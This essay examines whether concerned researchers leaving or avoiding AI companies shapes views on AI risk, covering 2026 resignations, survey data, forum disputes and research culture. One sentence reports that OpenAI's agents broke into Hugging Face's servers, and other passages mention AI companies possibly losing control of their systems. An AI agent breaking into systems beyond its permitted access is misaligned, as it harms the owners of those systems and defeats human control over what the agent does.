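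The company researchers took the possibility more seriously than the academics. All of them said they and their colleagues regularly discussed it at work. Several academics had given it little thought, and one person said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One former company researcher thought the difference arose because people inside the companies had watched AI improve faster than sceptics predicted. Others pointed out that academics who strongly believe in powerful AI are the most likely to join these companies, and that the companies have investors to impress.

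Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 people they invited, and they found 10 of the 25 through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. People interested in AI risk were probably more likely to hear about the interviews and to accept. People can also take a scenario seriously without expecting it to end in disaster. One company researcher expected AI to take over research gradually, with plenty of time for people to see it happening.

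Company staff could be both more worried about extinction than academics and keener to build AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found this combination among researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not think it inevitable, but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. People who expect AI to become very powerful can expect both greater harm and greater benefit from it. If many builders think this way, they may disagree with forum members more about whether to keep building than about how large the risk is.

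Company leaders, several of whom signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, may also differ from their staff. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, at least one participant had the impression that many staff do not share the worry about extinction that their leaders express in public. That impression depends heavily on which staff a person knows, and there seems to be no published survey in which leaders and staff answered the same question.

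One company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that even coworkers who were "not believers in AGI" took part in discussions about runaway AI progress, and that people at the top encouraged these discussions. Another was impressed by how openly the leaders raised such worries themselves. Neither remark shows how many staff privately disagree. A company could find out by asking all its employees the Expert Survey's question about extinction in an anonymous survey. It could then publish the answers of safety staff and capabilities staff separately.

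## What happens inside AI companies when worried people leave or stay away?

If the most worried builders resign from AI companies or refuse to join them, the builders who work there will be less worried on average. Suppose an AI company employs 1,000 builders, of whom 200 put the chance of a catastrophe at 40% and 800 put it at 5%, for a mean of 12%. If half of the worried group had turned the job down and been replaced by people who put the chance at 5%, the mean would be 8.5%. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because there would be no resignations to notice.

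### Should worried people refuse to build AI?

Many forum members believe that anyone worried about AI should stay out of capabilities work, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. Nate Soares of MIRI called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked people who do it for its own sake to stop. thezvi rated working on capabilities, or directly funding it, as "maximally bad", and warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up working on capabilities.

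Both statements appear in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), a LessWrong essay that argues against this norm. The essay calls the practice individual withdrawal. A government ban would bind everyone, and an agreement among companies would bind those that joined it, but a person who withdraws alone leaves the work to people who don't share the worry. According to the essay, individual withdrawal could slow AI somewhat but not stop it.

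The author expected the harm to be greater. Companies whose staff don't care about AI risk would hire fewer alignment researchers, and alignment researchers would then lose access to advanced models and the engineers building them. Governments would also have less reason to act. Everyone outside the forum regards "capabilities research" as simply AI research, so if worried people abandoned it, politicians who consult AI researchers would hear that there is no problem.

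The *Pacing the Frontier* letter later supported the point about credibility, since it was influential largely because people who build AI had signed it. But the author also thought that people who took the risk very seriously would probably build the first AGI with the utmost caution. That looks less likely now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's servers.

The best reply came from a commenter who conceded most of the drawbacks but wanted people to judge each case separately. Someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety can later check what they are really working on and whether social pressure has changed their mind. The commenter also defended some secrecy. If an idea would speed up AI and others are bound to discover it, a researcher can keep quiet until somebody else publishes it, then discuss it freely. The essay's author answered that fear distorts such judgements,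 because people dread making the problem worse more than they value making it better.

The same caution keeps some worried people quiet on the forums. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research internal by default, partly to avoid advancing AI capabilities. A person involved later thought MIRI had been too secretive, even with other alignment researchers.

### Does safety work at AI companies do harm?

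Some critics think worried people should refuse safety jobs too. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) gave four reasons. He doubted that safety researchers could catch up with engineers who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Safety research can also help a company build better products. Under competitive pressure, managers can move safety staff to work they never agreed to do. And a visible safety team helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians, which Ellen called safety-washing.

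Ellen had criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising such jobs. The organisation replied that working at an AI company could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role outside safety. Another commenter argued that if a worried person refuses the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the safety-washing will continue. The commenter added that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a company whose staff keep hearing persuasive warnings will end up more careful than one whose staff never hear them. The commenter thought a capabilities job might be even better than a safety job, because capabilities staff see more of what the company is developing and managers can't dismiss their worries as a safety team's usual complaint.

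The composition argument is weakest for safety jobs. In Field's small survey, safety researchers were far more worried than other AI experts, and the 2023 essay reported more qualified applicants than jobs in alignment. If a worried person turns down a safety job, it will probably go to another worried person, so the mix of views inside the company will barely change. A capabilities job is more likely to go to someone unworried. The norm is therefore strongest against the jobs where a worried person's refusal would most reduce concern inside the company, though these are also the jobs where a talented person would do the most to speed up AI.

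Ellen thought it was a mistake to consider each person's decision separately. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at AI companies, a whole community might come to see the work as harmful and begin to restrict it. He also objected that a company is more than its staff's opinions, because it hires and fires people as it competes for profit.

### The resignations of 2026

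In February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Their reasons varied. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, published a two-page resignation letter with footnotes.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. He was a capabilities builder who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote in a statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but believed they had to get there first because nobody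 else would act responsibly.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that he was joining METR because the public could not see what was happening inside the companies. An AI company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his departure in an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, and that AI companies needed backup systems against human error like those in nuclear power plants. He thought new rules alone would not be enough because the problem was the culture. OpenAI replied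 that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Five days later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked others to follow. *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. Coxon had asked company researchers only to consider calling for different conditions.

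### Is it better to leave or to stay?

Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He recalled once playing down warnings himself, because he needed to believe his work was harmless in order to keep doing it. He also had jobs to fill at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he wrote that it lacked time and people.

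Leaving can make a warning more believable. Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of Anthropic's technology, because he quit two months before his shares would have vested. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He could not have drawn that attention by resigning if he had followed the norm against capabilities work and never joined.

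Some staff can give the same warning without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. OpenAI staff may have felt less free to warn publicly after the dismissals of October 2026.

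Bengio conceded that staff who stay also have information and resources that outsiders lack. Some hope to use what they learn to sound the alarm if their company is about to do something disastrous. One critic, who advises engineers against joining, doubts this will work because companies will probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff. A known whistleblower is also unlikely to see any more of it, and an employee who has only one chance to speak out may keep waiting for clearer evidence until it is too late.

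It is hard to tell how much safety staff restrain their employers. The News International reported that by early October OpenAI had cancelled its latest model after tests revealed safety problems and had stopped training its most advanced models. This is a reason for worried staff to stay, because someone has to run such tests and persuade managers to act on the results. But outside investigators and bad publicity were also putting pressure on the company, and the article does not identify who persuaded it.

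Worried staff can also stay without restraining anyone. Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues and found broad agreement about the danger, according to an interview carried by The Bhutanese. They stayed because they thought the race would happen anyway and they could at least make their own work as safe as possible. Staff like these keep average worry high, but the company may behave as it would without them. Developers who kept working on Facebook's projects after the Cambridge Analytica scandal even contributed more than before.

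### How a workplace or a forum can distort judgement

In 2026 an OpenAI researcher wrote on LessWrong that thinking about safety research inside AI companies was extremely distorted, and that people should consider this before taking a job at one. Staff have an incentive to do work that advances capabilities or improves a product. They have little incentive to think hard about how a safety method that works on today's models might fail on much more powerful ones. They also come to see their company's success as good in itself, which the researcher thought was especially common at Anthropic.

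Other pressures were harder to notice. Company staff trust what they can observe far more than abstract arguments, though the researcher thought LessWrong could use slightly more of this habit. They can easily justify their work as a tiny improvement to something huge, so they neglect more ambitious projects. They also overrate what they know from inside the company and underrate work done elsewhere.

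That last habit could lead builders to stop reading the forums. A participant in the thread quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, on what happens to officials who receive secret information. Whenever an outsider speaks, they begin to wonder whether that person would say the same if they knew the secrets, and eventually they stop listening. Ellsberg thought officials took two or three years to learn how limited and unreliable secret information can be. Someone replied that this matched their own experience exactly, but that most AI company staff had not been there that long.

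As evidence of distortion, the researcher said typical company staff often underestimate both how fast capabilities will advance and how alarming alignment failures will be, but conceded that many other people also underestimate capabilities. Researchers could test this by asking company staff and outsiders for the same forecasts and scoring them later. For now the claim rests on one researcher's impression, though other participants found it credible because the researcher was an insider.

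The researcher thought LessWrong had its own distortions, roughly opposite to those at the companies, and recommended spending time in both places and trying to correct for both. Another participant objected that this sounded like the fallacy of assuming that the truth lies in the middle. People can easily place themselves at the centre of a debate if they choose its two ends after the fact, or judge the range of opinion by the people they happen to meet. The participant guessed that the companies' distortions were much larger, but admitted that this would be hard to prove to someone who began with the opposite view.

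The objection is sound if the two errors differ in size. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of catastrophe, company staff say 10% and forum members say 35%. Someone who takes the midpoint will say 22.5%, which is further from 30% than the forum's estimate. The researcher did not really claim that the two were equal. The researcher had been frustrated by LessWrong members who copied its ideas without understanding them, but later wrote that LessWrong was "much closer to sane".

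### Have enough people left to matter?

The publicly known resignations of 2026 are too few to change the average opinion at AI companies. Seven people resigned, counting the four who left in February and Benton, Coxon and Robinson, and OpenAI dismissed three more researchers. *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count of about 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It criticises her count for not defining a safety job. Even if all ten people who left had been among the 373, they would have made up less than 3% of them.

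About 200 of those safety staff work at OpenAI, a figure that also came up in court, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). They range from people who design guardrails for current products to alignment researchers, so a small group could lose most of its members without much effect on the total. In 2024, for example, the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI fell from about 30 to about 16, Kokotajlo told Fortune. The company also disbanded its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI smarter than people, although other teams took over some of the research.

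There seem to be no published figures on how long safety staff stay or where they go next. The available data cover engineers and researchers in general. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years. DeepMind had kept 78% and OpenAI 67% (Fortune, 2025). According to the data company Zeki, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

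At a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the views of new hires matter much more than resignations. In the imaginary company of 1,000 builders, suppose 20 of the worried group resign and the company hires 22 people for each of them:

| Stage | Builders at 40% | Builders at 5% | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 800 | 12% |
| After 20 worried builders resign | 180 | 800 | 11.4% |
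| After 440 less worried people join | 180 | 1,240 | 9.4% |

If a fifth of the new hires were worried, the same share as among the original staff, the mean would end at 11.6%, almost where it began. A norm that discourages worried people from applying could therefore change a company more than publicized resignations do.

Worried people may also be moving between companies. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, though it expected some movement towards a fashionable newer company. If those who moved were more worried than average, OpenAI's staff became less worried and Anthropic's more so, while the overall level of worry across the two companies stayed the same. That would fit Coxon's comparison of the two workplaces and the larger share of Anthropic employees who signed the July letter. But Anthropic may have attracted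 more worried people from the start, and neither SignalFire nor Zeki recorded what the movers thought about AI risk.

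## Has the absence of builders decided which views dominate?

Worry about advanced AI was one of the reasons for founding LessWrong, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the departure of builders to those companies cannot have created that worry. Their absence may have helped preserve it, but founders, newcomers, donors, voting rules and progress in AI could also have done so. Worried views also dominate in fewer places than a regular forum reader might think.

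### Which views dominate, and where?

Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that about 70% of respondents called AI risks a top or near-top priority. Global health and poverty were rated equally high, so effective altruists as a whole are not focused only on AI. But respondents who described themselves as highly engaged rated AI risks higher than other respondents did, and they probably write more of what a forum visitor reads.

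A survey of members does not show which opinions readers see. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) uses 25,841 LessWrong posts and 708,807 replies to study how people argue, not what they think about AI. A researcher could sort the same archive by the author's view of AI risk and see which posts scored highest each year.

Opinion is more evenly divided on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show whose guests include AI company leaders and their critics. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. On jobs, optimistic conclusions outnumbered pessimistic ones by 66 to 36. A guest who gave several conclusions was counted several times, and the host chooses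 whom to invite, so these counts do not show that the presence of builders made the show more balanced.

The podcast study suggests what builders could add to a debate. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun argued on the show that AI will improve gradually and that defences will keep up. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require complex software that never had a bug, and people might not survive the first failure. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

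Koçak and colleagues traced about two thirds of the disagreements underlying all the opposing arguments about existential risk to forecasts or to cause and effect, and only 19% to current facts. Unpublished facts from inside an AI company might therefore resolve fewer disagreements than forum members hope. Still, someone who trains models may have a better idea of what causes them to misbehave, which is a question of cause and effect.

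At research conferences, AI safety shares the field with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased software. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on the two subjects at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics, and 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. The camps overlap more than this suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both. But just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, so a researcher in one could easily miss the other.

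The idea of AI risk in financial news is broader still. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) divides news articles into 18 topics and keeps 14 as relevant. The most typical words of one topic include "musk", "tesla", "facebook", "child" and "content", which is far from what LessWrong members usually mean by AI risk.

### What else could have made the forums worried?

Each possible cause should leave a different pattern over time:

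| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Builders left | Leavers were less worried than stayers beforehand, and average worry rose as they went |
| Worried people joined | New members were already more worried than existing ones when they arrived |
| The founders set the tone | Worried views led from the first year, and later members resembled the founders |
| Donors favoured the subject | Attention to AI risk grew after grants arrived and shrank after they stopped |
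| Moderators and voters favoured worried views | Sceptical posts did worse after a change of rules or moderators |
| Arguments persuaded people | The same people became more worried after meeting the arguments |
| Events alarmed people | Worry jumped soon after a new model or an accident, on and off the forums |

The founders probably did the most to set LessWrong's tone. Alexander Kruel's interviews suggest that its members were already more worried about AI than outside researchers were before the exodus of 2013. But the founders' influence does not explain why AI later crowded out other subjects. An administrator attributed that change to newcomers interested in AI.

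Some of those people know the technology well. In LessWrong's 2024 census, 41 of the 267 people who named a field (15%) said they worked in AI or studied it, though the category does not separate AI company staff from students.

Donors have also strongly influenced who can work on AI risk full-time. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient. But funding doesn't fully explain interest in AI risk. The Future Fund closed after FTX collapsed in 2022, yet effective altruists gave AI risks a higher priority in 2024 than in 2022, while most other causes fell. Coefficient's grants may have reduced the effect of that loss.

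Single events cannot explain the whole rise either, because AI risks have climbed steadily in the EA Surveys since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Events may explain more of the recent increase. Many builders who signed the July 2026 letter were responding to AI's growing ability to do AI research. If forum members and builders became more worried for the same reason, builders' absence from the forums did not cause the change.

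The effect of voting is harder to judge, but the forums created a natural test when they let readers vote on agreement separately from quality. If readers had been using quality votes to punish unpopular opinions, sceptical comments should have scored higher on quality after the change. A fair test would compare comments of similar quality from before and after the change.

### What repeated surveys show

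Repeated surveys could in principle separate the effects of people leaving, joining and being persuaded. The best available data on persuasion come from *Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017), which matched 184 people across the 2015 and 2017 EA Surveys. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and 7 lowered it from that level. The net shift was 29 people, or nearly 16 percentage points, and none of it came from people joining or leaving.

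Newcomers seem to have lowered the average priority given to AI. In 2017, about half of the respondents who had discovered effective altruism by 2013 rated AI a top or near-top priority, and those who had come later were less likely to do so. Exposure to effective altruism may change people's minds about AI, or those who remain unconvinced may leave. Hurford and Barnett preferred the first explanation, and data from the matched respondents support it, but sceptics could also have been leaving.

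The published analysis does not estimate the effect of people leaving, though the 2015 answers could provide a rough figure. Suppose that 40% of all 2015 respondents favoured AI that year, compared with 45% of the 184 who answered again in 2017. Losing the others would then have raised the share favouring AI by 5 points. This estimate would be doubtful because people who skipped the second survey may still have been active members, and those who answered twice are likely to be unusually committed. The analysis also did not separate builders from other respondents, and people can give AI a higher priority without thinking a catastrophe more likely.

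Later EA Surveys do not solve the problem. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* acknowledges that, without following the same people over time, its analysts could not tell whether respondents had changed their minds or different people had responded. The 2024 results also come from a separate sample. They show that more engaged members are more concerned about AI. This could be because engaged members hear more of the arguments and are persuaded, but the results fit equally well with sceptics losing interest and leaving.

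LessWrong's census is even less suitable. *2022 Survey Results* records 186 respondents, about a quarter of whom had taken an earlier census. The 2024 census had 279, about half of whom had taken one before. A change in the average could therefore reflect who answered. To measure the three parts, the organisers would have to link each person's answers across years, as the EA Survey did with scrambled email addresses, and question people who had stopped visiting.

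### Is slowing AI a "sacred" value?

A dispute on the EA Forum shows how members treated one dissenter who became a builder. In April 2025, three people left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, to found Mechanize, the startup whose goal is to automate all work. One of them, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the 2017 survey analysis), wrote on the forum that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other principles did. He said a prominent member had called him a "sellout and traitor" on X for co-founding the company, and he offered this as "a little bit of evidence" for his view.

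Other participants identified his accuser as Holly Elmore, the founder of the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. They disagreed about whether she was still prominent among effective altruists, and some considered her group fringe. Her remark is therefore weak evidence of what most members felt.

Barnett argues for faster AI mainly for the sake of people alive today. In comments listed on his forum profile, he says that people whom AI-assisted medicine could have saved would die during a long delay, perhaps including his own relatives. He finds the long-term arguments for delay weak and uncertain, but he thinks developers should balance speed against safety.

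Several people who disagreed with Barnett defended him. One called the accusation unreasonable and thought worse of Elmore for making it. Another pointed out that Barnett had publicly argued against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so he could hardly have betrayed a cause he never supported. When Barnett's comment fell to a score of minus one, a critic who found his defence unpersuasive asked readers not to vote it below zero, because it deserved a hearing.

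Others thought that founding a company had changed the nature of the disagreement. One critic argued that a community can let people debate almost anything and still have rules about what they do. Critics also objected that Epoch had received grants from donors who cared about AI safety, and they feared that Mechanize would use the results to speed up AI. Barnett replied that nobody had redirected any grants and that Mechanize did not plan to "meaningfully" use Epoch's benchmarks or tools. When a critic remarked that this word left him a lot of room, Barnett complained that people were treating an accusation without evidence as credible. He had compared such behaviour to a cult's, but conceded that the comparison had probably made the argument more heated.

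Barnett was heard, though he had to spend much of the discussion defending his character instead of his views on AI. The dispute did not drive him away at once, and he returned to defend Mechanize when it announced plans to automate software engineering. The same critic again asked readers not to vote him below zero. His profile shows 413 comments and 4,191 karma, enough for each of his strong votes to count for at least six points. Critics elsewhere also took the founders seriously. In *You Better Mechanize*, thezvi wrote a long rebuttal but accepted that starting the company made sense given the founders' beliefs, many of which thezvi thought wrong.

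Barnett is not a typical builder, however. He was an experienced forum writer with unpopular opinions before he started the company, so he knew what to expect. An engineer with no karma might read the same exchange and decide never to post. One participant suggested that either effective altruists had less of an orthodoxy on AI than people thought, or those who disagreed with it were no longer effective altruists. It is impossible to tell which from the thread, because people who had already left were unlikely to reply.

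The dispute could also narrow the debate by changing whom organisations hire. One critic thought Mechanize had made it harder for donors to support forecasting groups with a range of opinions. Another participant disagreed that such groups should choose staff who share their values, and thought donors should simply find out what an organisation believes. If employers selected staff by their values, dissenters would be missing from the start. Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch, said its staff's range of views helped them work out what would happen. He had grown more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, so persuasion does not always make people more worried.

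### Is the field's culture closed?

Research on the field's culture points more to recruitment than to departures. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors argue that effective altruists, people concerned about existential risk and others with related interests have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine how this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

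Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a discussion group, discovers the forums and takes a job building language models, but still reads research on the forums after work. A builder like this stays in the community and brings its ideas into the company. If many builders follow this path, the forums may lack dissent because of whom they attract and train, even if few dissenting builders leave.

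This research has had a mixed reception in the field. When someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the few comments were mostly about readability, and one reader could not find the main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the danger of "monoculture" more seriously. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose how they tried to break their own results, so that outsiders can challenge them. This would help outsiders check a claim but would not give them a reason to spend time on it.

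Some researchers defend close networks because they save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that working with someone he knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. These habits would keep the circle small whether or not builders had left the forums.

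How researchers define AI safety may narrow the field further. On a simple definition, any project that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations talk. A builder who works on fairness or fraud might reduce harm every day without seeing the forums' discussion of "safety" as relevant to the job.

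### Do builders need the forums?

Builders lose little by ignoring a forum if they can speak directly to decision-makers. AI researchers and engineers had access to leading figures in business and politics by 2020, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). They also tried to influence policy early, while officials still treated it as a technical matter. At that stage, a few well-placed experts can have the most influence over which options others later debate.

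Money may also influence what researchers publish. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who wrote the introduction to a journal issue on AI and power. They argue that the wealth, power and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can discuss. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

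AI companies may also influence safety research without winning any argument on LessWrong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of donors associated with them. He considers the surge misguided. Students and researchers need money and supervisors, so they have good reason to follow such preferences even if nobody defends them in public.

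Builders can have great influence without making reassuring views dominant. Some critics argue that warnings about extinction, including those from company leaders, help technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers that executives are prominent but not alone, and that companies in for-profit markets commonly behave this way whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

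So a company can agree with forum members about the danger but still oppose the laws they want. To find out who has more influence, a researcher could compare successive drafts of an AI bill with the changes that companies and forum writers each requested. This might still tell us little about ordinary builders, because executives speak for their companies, and a legislator who met only executives might never hear how much their staff disagree.
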